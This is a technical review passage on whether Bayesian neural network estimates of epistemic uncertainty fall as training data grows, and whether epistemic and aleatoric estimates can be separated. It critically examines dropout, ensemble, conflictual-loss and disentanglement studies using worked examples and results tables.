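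With $\bar y=1$, the dropout rate is 44% after one example, 1.7% after nine and about $5\times10^{-22}$ after 99. The epistemic variance after 99 examples is then practically zero, while the exact value is 0.01, so learning the rate can make the variance far too small. The single weight is an extreme case because dropping it loses the whole prediction, and redundant units should make the rate fall more slowly. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression with any number of features, the best rate approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit. Osband and colleagues note that learning the rate does not guarantee how quickly the approximation improves or how close it is to exact inference.

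Gal and colleagues tested the method on points from the line $y=2x+8$ with noise of standard deviation 1. They used networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units and averaged three runs for each training-set size. As the training set grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, the epistemic estimate fell, and the aleatoric estimate approached the true value of 1. An earlier version of the experiment in *Deep Insights* plots the epistemic standard deviation on an axis from 0.6 to 1.1, so it fell by roughly half at most. Under the $1/N$ rule for the variance, a thousand times as much data would cut the standard deviation by a factor of about 32. In this case the learned rate fell, as it should, but much too slowly.

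On MNIST, a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units reached 98.6% accuracy, the same as with hand-tuned dropout. The dropout rates again fell as the training set grew, reaching zero in the first two layers but varying little in the last two. With rates of zero, every draw uses the same weights in those layers, so the epistemic estimate leaves out uncertainty about the low-level features, as in a network with a distribution over only its last layer. Wider networks kept higher rates in the later layers, so the epistemic estimate depends on the ratio of images to units, as it does with the mean-field approximation.

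### A distribution over the last layer only

In the molecular networks of Choi and colleagues, as noted above, the last layer's weights became more uncertain with more data while the predictions became less uncertain. These networks turn a molecule into 64 numbers $z_1,\dots,z_{64}$, called features, which the last layer combines into a prediction. With mean-field weights, the epistemic variance of the output is approximately

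$$\sum_{i=1}^{64}z_i^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of weight $i$. Suppose that there are only two features. With little data, both are 2 and both weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the variance is 0.02. With more data, the features are 2 and 0.1, and the standard deviations are 0.02 and 0.20. The average standard deviation has risen from 0.05 to 0.11, but the variance has fallen to 0.002, because the uncertain weight now multiplies a feature close to zero.

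Choi and colleagues call this latent-posterior alignment and found the same pattern in all six of their molecular data sets. To test whether alignment causes the fall in uncertainty, they added penalties during training that disrupt alignment. Uncertainty rose, but accuracy also fell, so some of the rise may reflect worse networks.

Choi and colleagues leave open why the weight distributions broaden, but the mean-field formula suggests an answer. For a last-layer weight, the curvature $c$ is the sum of $z_i^2$ over the training examples, divided by the noise variance $s^2$. If the network stops using a feature, the feature's values are near zero, so the standard deviation of its weight returns towards the prior's value of 1 and raises the average over all the weights. For a feature in use, the average of $z_i^2\sigma_i^2$ over the training examples is at most $s^2/N$. If this is right, the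 distributions of the weights on features in use narrow as usual with more data, but the average over all the weights does not show this. The argument does not depend on the input being a molecule, but Choi and colleagues did not test image networks.

### Random starts and random data in an ensemble

Deep ensembles have no KL term and no dropout rate, so the spread among their members comes from the random starting weights and the random order of the images. In the example of two equally bright pixels, both weights of a linear filter always receive the same input, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step. The difference between them therefore stays at its starting value. For pixels of (1, −1), the members' outputs keep their original standard deviation, 1.41 for standard normal starts, however many images they train on. For pixels of (1, 1), all the members converge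 to the same output after training on a single image. With a noise variance of 1, the exact posterior for that output would still have a standard deviation of 0.82 after one image.

In this example the ensemble is uncertain in the right place, but it misses the uncertainty that comes from having seen one noisy sample of data and not another. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* measures how large this missing part is for real networks. The procedure gives the training examples random weights, which imitates drawing a different training set, and trains a whole ensemble on each reweighted set. For CIFAR-10 this meant 25 sets with 25 networks each. Let $p_{D,s}$ be the prediction of the network trained on set $D$ with random seed $s$, $\bar p_D$ the average over seeds, and $\bar p$ the average over everything. The mutual information then splits into

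$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_D\big[H(\bar p_D)\big]}_{\text{data sample}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\Big[H(\bar p_D)-\mathbb{E}_s\big[H(p_{D,s})\big]\Big]}_{\text{random training}}$$

On CIFAR-10, the part due to the data sample was 0.11 times as large as the part due to random training. This ratio was 0.30 on ImageNet, 0.37 on a set of news articles, and largest, at 0.66, on a set of only 900 skin lesion images. An ordinary ensemble's estimate was 84% to 98% of the random-training part. The result depends somewhat on how the procedure simulates a new training set. When it drew images at random with replacement, which leaves some out, the CIFAR-10 ratio rose from 0.11 to 0.24.

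The paper concludes that someone who wants less uncertain predictions may do better to train a larger ensemble than to collect more data. This does not follow from the ratios, which measure how much the predictions would change with a different training set of the same size, not with a larger one. If both parts halved whenever the training set doubled, the ratio would stay the same and more data would still halve the total. The paper repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 5% and 25% of the images and got ratios of 0.21 and 0.22, but it reports only the ratios, so we can't tell whether either part shrank.

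Adding members to the ensemble raises the epistemic estimate on average, because of the bias described earlier. It also improves the averaged prediction, which depends less on any one random start. On CIFAR-10, single networks were 83% accurate and the 25-member ensemble was 89% accurate. This improvement is a good reason to train more networks, but more data should bring a different benefit, which is lower epistemic uncertainty.

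In a small experiment, the same paper compares two uncertainty estimates for LeNet-5 trained on 6,000 MNIST digits. One approximates how a single trained network would change if the training set changed, and the other uses Monte Carlo dropout at a fixed rate of 0.5. The dropout estimates were about ten times larger. The paper suggests that the approximation misses the randomness of training because it starts from one network. The dropout rate may also contribute, since a rate of 0.5 produces a large spread regardless of how many digits the network was trained on.

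## Experiments that varied the amount of training data

The usual experiment is to train the same architecture on increasingly large subsets of one data set and average the epistemic uncertainty estimate over a fixed set of test images. In dropout networks, the estimate has mostly fallen with more data, as theory predicts, but more slowly than the $1/N$ rule. In ensembles trained on a few hundred images, it has sometimes risen.

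### Depth maps and street scenes

Kendall and Gal ran an early experiment of this kind in 2017. They trained DenseNet, a convolutional network whose layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers, on a quarter, a half and all of two small data sets. Make3D, used for predicting depth, has 400 training images of outdoor scenes. CamVid has 367 training images of street scenes, in which every pixel belongs to one of 11 classes. Kendall and Gal estimated epistemic uncertainty using dropout at a rate of 0.2 after each convolution. For depth, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates are both variances. For street scenes, the aleatoric estimate is an entropy and the epistemic estimate is a variance of the scores before softmax.

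| Training set | Performance | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make3D, 100 images | error 5.76 m | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Make3D, 200 images | error 4.62 m | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| Make3D, 400 images | error 3.87 m | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| CamVid, about 92 images | overlap 57.2% | 0.106 | 0.00196 |
| CamVid, about 184 images | overlap 62.9% | 0.156 | 0.00166 |
| CamVid, 367 images | overlap 67.5% | 0.111 | 0.00136 |

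The error is a root-mean-square error, and the overlap compares predicted regions with true ones.

The epistemic estimate fell each time the training data doubled. Under the $1/N$ rule, each doubling would halve it, but the two doublings cut it by 43% and 37% on Make3D and by 15% and 18% on CamVid. Since dropout at a fixed rate has no parameter that sets the spread, the fall must have come from weights that made the output less sensitive to dropped units.

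Kendall and Gal describe the aleatoric estimate as approximately constant, which is fair for Make3D, where it changed by at most 7%. On CamVid it rose by 47% with the first doubling of the training data and then fell by 29%. The rise was larger than the 31% drop in the epistemic estimate over the whole range. They report only one value per training-set size, so these aleatoric changes may be due to chance. Chance may also explain part of the epistemic changes on CamVid, which are small, although they all go in the expected direction.

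Two features of the set-up make the Make3D numbers harder to interpret. Kendall and Gal used the same weight decay in all their experiments, which in the variational derivation of dropout implies a prior that narrows as $N$ grows. The prior was therefore half as wide for 400 images as for 100. Make3D also has no depth labels beyond 70 meters, and Kendall and Gal note that these distances dominate the epistemic uncertainty in their example images. Since the averages cover every test pixel, much of the 7.73 may come from regions such as sky, where the network had no labels however many images it was trained on.

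They also tested the networks on NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs unlike either training set. Epistemic uncertainty was higher there than on familiar images in all four comparisons. The effect of more training data depended on the task. For the depth network, going from 100 to 400 outdoor images cut the indoor epistemic variance from 15.0 to 4.87. For the street-scene network, more training data raised the indoor value slightly, from 0.0109 to 0.0118.

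Kendall and Gal conclude that data can explain away epistemic uncertainty except on out-of-distribution images. Only the street-scene result fits this conclusion. The depth network's epistemic uncertainty on indoor images fell with more training data, perhaps because outdoor scenes taught it something about depth in general, or perhaps because it became falsely confident. Its errors on those images would help to decide between these explanations, but Kendall and Gal do not report them.

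Their other conclusion, that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar images, also holds for only one of the tasks. The depth network's aleatoric variance was lower on indoor images (0.388 and 0.461) than on Make3D. The street-scene network's aleatoric entropy more than doubled on unfamiliar images, from 0.106 to 0.247 when trained on a quarter of the data and from 0.111 to 0.264 when trained on all of it.

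### Chest X-rays and cracked specimens

Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of training set sizes on chest X-rays in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*. They trained ten classifiers on nested subsets, from about 138 images to 137,593, to detect eight findings such as fluid around the lungs. The network was a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network, with about 21 million weights, and was pre-trained on other images. Every five epochs they ran 30 dropout passes on 34,860 validation images and recorded the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities.

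More data gave a lower standard deviation at every epoch and for each of the eight findings. But all the runs used the same number of epochs and a batch size of 48, so networks with more data had also received far more updates by any given epoch. An epoch took three updates with 138 images and about 2,870 with the full set, so by epoch 30 the smallest run had made about 90 updates and the largest about 86,000. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training.

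The standard deviation also changed during training on the same data. In every run it dropped over the first 20 to 30 epochs, reached a minimum close to the minimum of the validation loss, and then rose as the network overfitted. An exact posterior would not depend on the number of epochs. Hauke and colleagues present the late rise as an advantage because it gives a warning of overfitting that the predicted probabilities do not. The rise is useful for that, but the standard deviation measured for a given training-set size depends on when training stops.

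The dropout standard deviation helped to find wrong predictions. Ranking predictions by confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.74, and adding the standard deviation raised it to 0.77. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction ranks as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one.

Cho, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks*, used a more accurate method of inference on a much smaller problem. Their network estimates the strain across a carbon-fiber specimen from 12 sensors. It has three fully connected layers of 100 units and no convolutions. They drew 1,000 samples of the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an efficient method related to the random walk described earlier. They trained the network on 300, 500, 700 and 900 measurements per experiment, with four training experiments on each of eight specimens.

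The epistemic estimate for a specimen with a 12-millimeter crack shrank at each step, while its spatial pattern stayed much the same. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that their two estimates are valid. But to balance the likelihood against the prior, they divided the network's learned noise standard deviation by 20 when sampling, which affects the posterior in the same way as counting every measurement 400 times. They also centered the prior on weights already trained on the same data. Both choices tend to make the posterior too narrow, so the epistemic estimates could shrink at each step and still be too small.

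The learned noise levels, one for each of the eight components of the strain pattern, should not depend on the amount of data. But their sum fell from 0.346 with 300 measurements to 0.283 with 500, 0.270 with 700 and 0.258 with 900. Cho and colleagues call the changes marginal and negligible above 500 measurements. Over the whole range, the sum fell by about a quarter, probably because a variance learned from errors includes some error caused by lack of data. The sampler uses these noise levels, so the epistemic estimate shrank partly because they fell.

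### When more images raise the estimate

On very small training sets, epistemic uncertainty can rise with more data, contrary to theory. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ten ResNet-18s (18-layer convolutional networks) on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information on its test images. Mutual information rose with more data up to about 1,000 training images and fell after that.

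With small training sets, the estimate was also uninformative, because the images that the ensemble misclassified had epistemic uncertainty similar to that of the images it classified correctly. With large sets, the misclassified images had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty.

A likely reason is that networks can agree either because they have all learned the answer or because none of them has learned anything. A barely trained classifier usually gives every class a similar probability, so ten such networks agree closely and their mutual information is close to zero. A little training makes their predictions differ, which raises the mutual information. More training data then brings their predictions together around the right answers, which lowers it.

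To see how the effect depends on network size, Fellaji and Pennerath switched to fully connected networks with two hidden layers, using either an ensemble of ten or dropout at a rate of 0.5. On MNIST, estimated epistemic uncertainty fell with more data for every network size. On CIFAR-10, it formed a diagonal ridge across the grid of network and data sizes. It dipped for large networks trained on few images, where they had expected it to be highest, and they named this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. Accuracy showed nothing unusual there.

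The hole can impair the detection of unfamiliar images. Fellaji and Pennerath tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which should have had higher epistemic uncertainty than the CIFAR-10 test images. For large networks trained on little data, the house numbers had lower epistemic uncertainty, so using it to pick out the unfamiliar images worked worse than guessing. The same happened for small networks trained on a lot of data, for reasons the paper leaves open.

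Fellaji and colleagues then measured how often the mutual information fell, as it should, when the training set grew. They again used networks with two fully connected layers, from 128 and 64 units up to 2,048 and 1,024. The networks received raw images for MNIST, and 512 features from a pretrained ResNet-34 with fixed weights for CIFAR-10 and the house numbers. The subsets ranged from 0.5% to 100% of the training images, each containing the previous one. The reported percentages are consistent with a grid of 13 data sizes and five network sizes, which gives 60 steps to a larger training set. At each step, the data grew by a factor of about 1.6. The table gives the share of steps at which the mutual information fell.

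| | Dropout | Ensemble | Conflictual ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | 91.67% | 88.33% | 96.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.67% | 41.67% | 98.33% |

On CIFAR-10, more data lowered the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty in 25 of 60 cases. The randomness of training could explain a few of the other 35, but not all of them if uncertainty fell steadily as data increased. The percentages record only the direction of each change, so they do not show how large the rises were compared with the falls.

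Dropout did worse when Fellaji and colleagues combined it with label smoothing, which replaces each training label with a mixture of the true class and an even spread over all classes. The share on CIFAR-10 fell from 76.67% to 38.33%. This fits the explanation above, because label smoothing pulls all predictions towards the same even spread and so makes them agree.

### Larger networks

Fellaji and colleagues also expected epistemic uncertainty to grow with the size of the network, because a network with more weights can fit the same data in more ways. Instead, it almost always fell. With dropout, moving to a larger network raised the mutual information in none of the 52 steps on MNIST, none on the house numbers and 6 on CIFAR-10. With ensembles, it rose in 0, 9 and 8 steps, respectively.

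Verdoja and Kyrki's formula already predicts this for dropout. The variance it gives is roughly inversely proportional to the number of units that contribute to the same function, so a wider layer with the same dropout rate gives a smaller spread.

It is less clear that epistemic uncertainty should grow with network size in neural networks. In linear regression, extra features raise the epistemic variance if every weight keeps the same prior. Programs normally initialize wider layers with smaller weights so that the outputs stay about the same size, and priors for wide networks often follow the same rule. Under such a prior, a wider network's predictions need not vary more before it has seen any data, and there is no strong reason for them to be more uncertain afterwards. The rise in the estimates with more data on CIFAR-10 is a more serious problem than their behavior with network size.

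### A loss that makes the networks disagree

The remedy that Fellaji and colleagues propose is the *conflictual loss*. They train one network for each class, ten in all, and each network has a slight preference for its own class $c$:

$$L_c(w)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)+\lambda\log p(c\mid x_i,w)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second rewards the network for giving some probability to class $c$, whatever the image's label. They set $\lambda$ to 0.05, which amounts to adding one false example of class $c$ for every 20 real examples. With little data, the ten networks favor ten different classes, so they disagree and the mutual information is high. With more data, the real labels outweigh this preference wherever the images are clear.

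The share of steps in the right direction rose to 98.33% on CIFAR-10 (see the table above). The estimate also grew with network size in at least 96% of steps on all three data sets, although the loss was not designed to achieve this. Accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly.

The preference never fades, however. In a Bayesian model the prior contributes a fixed amount, and the likelihood outgrows it as examples accumulate. The conflictual term sits inside the sum over the training images, so it grows as fast as the likelihood does. Take an image that is plainly a 7, and networks flexible enough to fit any amount of data. The network that favors "1" minimizes its loss by giving "7" a probability of

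$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}=0.952$$

and "1" the remaining 0.048. The other networks do the same with their own classes, except for the one that favors "7", which gives it a probability of 1. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.271 and the average entropy is 0.172, so the mutual information is 0.099 nats however many sevens the networks have seen. The exact posterior's mutual information would go to zero.

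The curve for conflictual ensembles therefore falls reliably, but towards the wrong limit. Their estimates were also much larger than those of ordinary ensembles, at 0.245 against 0.014 on MNIST, averaged over the whole grid. The conflictual ensemble was better than the ordinary one at detecting unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 74.2% against 69.1%, but worse on MNIST, at 86.2% against 88.3%. It was also worse at detecting its own mistakes on all three data sets, by margins that ranged from slight to clear.

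### Whether a poor posterior is the only possible cause

Fellaji and colleagues say the only possible cause of the rises is a poor approximation to the posterior, due to the randomness of gradient descent. But as explained above, their theorem does not rule out other causes. A prior that is wrong about the real labels can produce a rise and then a fall even when the posterior is exact.

Suppose that a model classifies a certain kind of image as "7" or "1". Its prior gives 98% of the probability to weights that predict an even split for such images, 1% to weights that give "7" a probability of 0.99, and 1% to weights that give it 0.01. In reality the images are all clear sevens. Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior after each label, and the mutual information for the next image is:

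| Labels seen, all "7" | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.078 |
| 7 | 0.197 |
| 12 | 0.036 |
| 20 | 0.0002 |

At the start, nearly all the plausible weights predict an even split between the two digits. After seven labels, some still predict an even split while others confidently predict "7". After 20, their predictions are similar again. The curve has the same shape as the one for the ResNet-18 ensemble, but it is computed exactly.

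When Fellaji and colleagues introduce the conflictual loss, they also attribute the low uncertainty on small data sets mostly to the choice of prior or, equivalently, of the regularization term in the loss. Label smoothing, which changes that term, made the problem worse, and the conflictual loss, which also changes it, nearly removed the problem. The conflictual networks used the same gradient descent, with the same randomness, as the networks that failed, so if that randomness were the only cause, changing the loss should not have helped so much.

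An ensemble is only loosely a sample from a posterior, and a poor approximation may still well add to the effect or account for most of it on some data sets. Running an accurate sampler on a small network with an ordinary prior, while varying the number of training images, would help test this. If the hump remained, the prior or the model would be responsible.

### Error measured against known probabilities

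All the curves so far track a network's own estimate, and no ordinary data set reveals how much a network really has left to learn, because nobody knows the true class probabilities of a photograph. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, got around this by generating the images. They trained a normalizing flow for each class, a kind of generative network that can also compute the probability density of any image. Bayes' rule then turns the densities into exact class probabilities $p(y\mid x)$ for every generated image. If a classifier predicts $q(y\mid x)$, its average loss splits into

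$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p)\big]+\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true probabilities $p$, and the epistemic error is the divergence of the prediction from $p$. The aleatoric part was 0.012 nats for images of cats, dogs and wild animals, and about 0.10 nats for images in the style of ImageNet. It necessarily stayed constant as the training set grew, because the entropy of $p$ doesn't depend on the classifier. For the animal images, the value depends on how the experimenters smoothed the probabilities.

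Khorasani and colleagues report that the epistemic error falls with training set size $N$ as a power law, $N^{-\alpha}$. For the animal images, with $N$ from 100 to 10,000, $\alpha$ was 0.039 for ResNet-50, about 0.03 for three other networks, and 0.135 for MobileNetV3, a small network for phones. With an exponent of 0.039, a hundred times as much data cuts the error by 16%, whereas under the $1/N$ rule it would fall by 99%.

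Another set of results in the same paper looks quite different:

| Training images | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Vision transformer | 0.131 | 0.141 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

ResNet-18's error fell by 79% between 100 and 10,000 images, which implies an exponent of about 0.34, nearly nine times the larger ResNet's. The paper does not explain the gap, but pre-training might. The networks with small exponents were already 92% to 96% accurate with 100 images, which is hard to reach from scratch and leaves less to gain from more data. The transformer's error rose twice as the training set grew and ended only 11% lower, so the power law does not describe it well.

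The clearest exception is MobileNetV3 on the ImageNet-style images. Its epistemic error was low for small training sets, spiked between roughly 2,000 and 10,000 images, and then declined. Khorasani and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted the small sets and became overconfident, which artificially lowered the error. Overconfidence could lower a network's own estimate of its uncertainty, but this error measures how far its predictions are from the true probabilities, and that distance is large when a network is confident and wrong. The cause of the low initial error is therefore still unclear.

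A network's epistemic estimate can be lower or higher than its epistemic error. Suppose that a smeared digit has a true probability of 0.5 of being a "7" and 0.5 of being a "1". If every weight draw gives (0.9, 0.1), the draws agree and the mutual information is zero, but the divergence from the truth is 0.511. If half of the draws give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9), the averaged prediction is right and its divergence is zero, but the mutual information is 0.368. The two quantities match on average only if the posterior is exact and the data come from the model.

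The results of Khorasani and colleagues therefore support the view that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, at least for convolutional networks on generated images. The experiment did not test whether a Bayesian network's estimate of that uncertainty also falls, because the classifiers had a single value for each weight and gave no such estimate. The paper recommends ensemble disagreement as a stand-in where the true probabilities are unknown. Plotting the disagreement and the true error on the same axes for the generated images would be a good way to check this advice.

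### A falling curve as a pass mark

Despite these complications, researchers who propose new methods often check them by testing whether estimated epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows. *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025), which is about reconstructing images such as CT scans from indirect measurements, treats such a fall in the average epistemic estimate as confirmation that the estimates behave as they should.

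Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, apply the same check to a classifier that needs only one pass per image. The network outputs the parameters of a distribution over probability vectors instead of sampling weights, and the spread of that distribution is the epistemic estimate. They trained a VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers, on seven subsets of CIFAR-10 ranging from 500 to 50,000 images. The average estimate on the test set fell as the subsets grew. They trace the requirement that epistemic uncertainty fall with more data to a 2022 paper by Bengs and colleagues. Two later studies, one of them their own, found that the standard version of this one-pass approach can fail the same test.

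So the test can catch a bad method. It is also fairly easy to pass for reasons that have little to do with epistemic uncertainty. The simplest one-pass classifiers output a Dirichlet distribution, which has a mean vector $\mu$ and a concentration $S$. A larger $S$ is supposed to mean that the network has more evidence. The total variance of the probabilities is

$$\frac{1-\sum_c\mu_c^2}{S+1}$$

With two classes and $S=10$, this estimate is 0.038 if the mean is (0.7, 0.3) and 0.016 if it is (0.9, 0.1). It falls by more than half because the network is more confident in its top class, even though the evidence is the same. More training data nearly always makes a classifier more accurate and, on familiar images, more confident, so an estimate of this kind can fall without any gain in evidence. The entropy of an ordinary softmax output may well fall with more data too, although it does not measure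 epistemic uncertainty.

Yoon and Kim write that the result shows only that their method behaves consistently with one requirement, not that it recovers a uniquely correct distribution. This caution is needed because the conflictual ensemble passes the test almost perfectly but has the wrong limit. A stricter test would also check how fast the epistemic estimate falls, whether it approaches zero on clear images, and whether the aleatoric estimate stays level.

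### The missing experiment

None of these studies used Bayes by Backprop on a convolutional network. Shridhar and colleagues compared networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but these datasets differ in much more than size. Choi and colleagues varied the amount of data, but their mean-field posterior covered only the last layer of a network for molecules. A search found no study that varied the number of training images for a mean-field convolutional network, although de Jong and colleagues' dataset-size test, discussed in the next section, may include such an experiment.

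The dropout and ensemble results are a poor guide to what such a study would find, because the spread of a mean-field posterior has a different source. The KL penalty could keep the curve flat for small training sets, where the ensemble curve rose. The number of images at which the curve begins to fall would be worth measuring.

The experiment could run on a single graphics card, because LeNet-5 is small. It would involve training the network on subsets of MNIST from 100 to 60,000 images, with several random starts for each. The weight on the KL term would have to stay fixed, for the reason given earlier. Networks trained on small subsets would need more epochs, or they would get far fewer updates than those trained on large ones, as happened with the chest X-rays.

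## Whether the two estimates measure separate things

Total uncertainty usually falls with more training data, so an estimate that also falls is not necessarily epistemic. Randomizing some of the training labels can distinguish the two, because the added noise raises total uncertainty but should leave an epistemic estimate roughly level.

### One test with more data and one with more noise

De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues combine both checks in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2026), using a benchmark they first posted in 2024. In the data test, they train the same network on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the training set, which should change only the epistemic estimate. In the noise test, they keep all the images and randomize 0% to 100% of the labels in steps of 10%, which should change only the aleatoric estimate.

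They train on the smaller sets for proportionally more epochs, so every network makes about the same number of updates. The chest X-ray experiment did not do this. On a toy problem with a fixed number of epochs, the networks with little data underfitted, and their lack of data appeared as aleatoric uncertainty.

Nobody can observe the true uncertainties, so de Jong and colleagues use the error rate as a stand-in. In the data test it represents the true epistemic uncertainty $U_e$, and in the noise test it represents the true aleatoric uncertainty $U_a$. They then compute the correlation $\rho$ between the error rate and each estimate, $u_a$ and $u_e$. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Their score is the average distance from the ideal values:

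$$\frac14\Big(|\rho(u_a,U_a)-1|+|\rho(u_e,U_e)-1|+|\rho(u_a,U_e)|+|\rho(u_e,U_a)|\Big)$$

Perfect separation scores 0. A network that returned its total uncertainty for both estimates would score 0.5 if that total followed the error rate perfectly, so a method needs a score well below 0.5 to show that it separates the two.

They compared Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of ten, Flipout, and DropConnect, which switches off single weights instead of whole units. The image networks had three convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer. These are the CIFAR-10 results with the mutual-information split:

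| | Epistemic, data test | Aleatoric, data test | Aleatoric, noise test | Epistemic, noise test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropout | 0.99 | −0.88 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.295 |
| DropConnect | 0.92 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.331 |
| Flipout | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.312 |
| Ensemble | 0.96 | −0.90 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.415 |

The epistemic estimate fell with more data for every method, as it should, but it also followed the label noise to some extent. The aleatoric estimate did worse in the data test. The negative correlations mean that it rose as the training set grew for every method except Flipout. Overconfidence is a likely reason. A network that passes over 500 images a hundred times as often as usual can fit them exactly and then classify most test images with near certainty, so each draw has low entropy. With more images, the network becomes less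 overconfident and the entropy rises.

De Jong and colleagues report the ensemble's score as 0.332 in one place and 0.415 in another, and its four correlations give 0.33. They call ensembles the best method overall, but across their four data sets, which also include clothing images, wine measurements and brain recordings, Flipout had the lowest average score, at 0.363 against 0.434 for the ensemble.

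They also tested the classifier that predicts noise on its own class scores. Its average results ranged from 0.507 to 0.729, so by this measure it did no better than reporting the total uncertainty as both estimates. This is probably because of how they compute its epistemic estimate. They add noise with the epistemic variance to the average class scores, apply softmax and take the entropy. If every weight draw gives a smeared digit equal scores for "1" and "7", the epistemic variance is zero, but the entropy is still 0.69, the maximum for two classes. Any ambiguous image therefore gets a high epistemic estimate.

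The Flipout network had distributions only over the weights of its fully connected part, so its convolutional filters had single values. The experiment therefore only partly substitutes for the missing test of how data size affects a fully mean-field convolutional network.

A correlation measures how closely a relationship follows a straight line, not how large the change is. An epistemic estimate that rose by only 1% in total, but exactly linearly with the noise, would get the worst possible mark for that part of the score. An estimate that was 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 at four evenly spaced error rates would have zero correlation with the error rate, although it doubled and then fell back.

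This weakens the most encouraging result in the paper. For an ensemble of three large convolutional networks on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate correlated strongly with the lack of data (0.97) and hardly at all with the noise (0.015). De Jong and colleagues conclude that the epistemic estimate works there and only the aleatoric one fails, because the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.95 in the data test. But they used four noise levels and a single run, which is too little to rule out a curve of this kind.

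### Flipout without a prior

Flipout did much worse in an earlier comparison. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) tested the same four kinds of method on a noisy curve and on FER+, a set of face photographs, each labeled with an emotion by ten people. Every network also output an estimate of the noise. Flipout gave almost no epistemic uncertainty on the curve, even outside the range of the training data, and none on the five ambiguous faces they examined, including some that it misclassified.

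They attribute this to Flipout's variance reduction and advise against using Flipout to separate uncertainties. However, Flipout reduces the variance of the gradients, not the variance of the weights. They trained Flipout with its prior disabled, which suggests another cause. Without the KL penalty, training tends to push every weight's standard deviation towards zero. The Flipout networks of de Jong and colleagues had a prior, and their epistemic estimates responded to the amount of data.

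Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori also found that the two estimates interact. Aleatoric uncertainty is a property of the data, so its estimate should not depend on how a network samples its weights, but the estimate did. On the curve, the true noise grew steadily from left to right. Beyond the training data, the ensemble and Flipout predicted constant noise, while a single ordinary network continued the upward trend. Changing the loss for the noise output also changed the epistemic estimates. With the loss that multiplies each example's term by a power of its predicted variance, Flipout's epistemic estimate shrank, and the ensemble's began to grow outside the training range, as it should. This evidence comes from inspecting plots and a few faces, so it shows that the estimates interact but not how strongly.

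### How much label noise raises the epistemic estimate

Toure and Stephens measured the size of the effect. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones, retrained the network and computed both estimates on unaltered test images, with 50 weight draws. Their ratio compares the relative changes in the average epistemic estimate $E$ and the average aleatoric estimate $A$ when a share $\alpha$ of the labels is random:

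$$R(\alpha)=\frac{(E_\alpha-E_0)/E_0}{(A_\alpha-A_0)/A_0}$$

If noise raises the aleatoric estimate by 200% and the epistemic estimate by 20%, the ratio of the epistemic increase to the aleatoric increase is 0.1. The paper treats ratios above 0.3 as substantial contamination.

They compared two networks on CIFAR-10. One was a small convolutional network trained from scratch. The other was a large ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, whose filters they froze so that only a new last layer learned from CIFAR-10. Both used the low-rank posterior described earlier. The table gives the absolute value of the ratio for mutual information and for its per-class approximation, the weighted variance sum.

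| Random labels | Scratch, mutual information | Scratch, weighted variance | Frozen, mutual information | Frozen, weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.040 | 0.047 | 1.830 | 1.970 |
| 20% | 0.012 | 0.007 | 1.344 | 1.435 |
| 30% | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.991 | 1.039 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.832 | 0.868 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.737 | 0.760 |

The choice of measure mattered far less than the choice of network. The weighted sum was slightly less sensitive to noise for the network trained from scratch and slightly more sensitive for the one with frozen filters. In the frozen network, mutual information rose about tenfold, from 0.0045 nats with clean labels to 0.047 with half of them random.

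Toure and Stephens conclude that freezing the filters is the cause, because the data set and the type of posterior were the same. But the networks also differed in size and architecture, and other frozen networks did much better. On the same frozen filters, a posterior without the rank limit gave a ratio for mutual information of 0.145 with 20% random labels and 0.026 with 50%. Toure and Stephens also describe only the last part of the small network as Bayesian, so its filters may have had single values too. If so, the benefit would come from training the filters on the task, not from giving them distributions.

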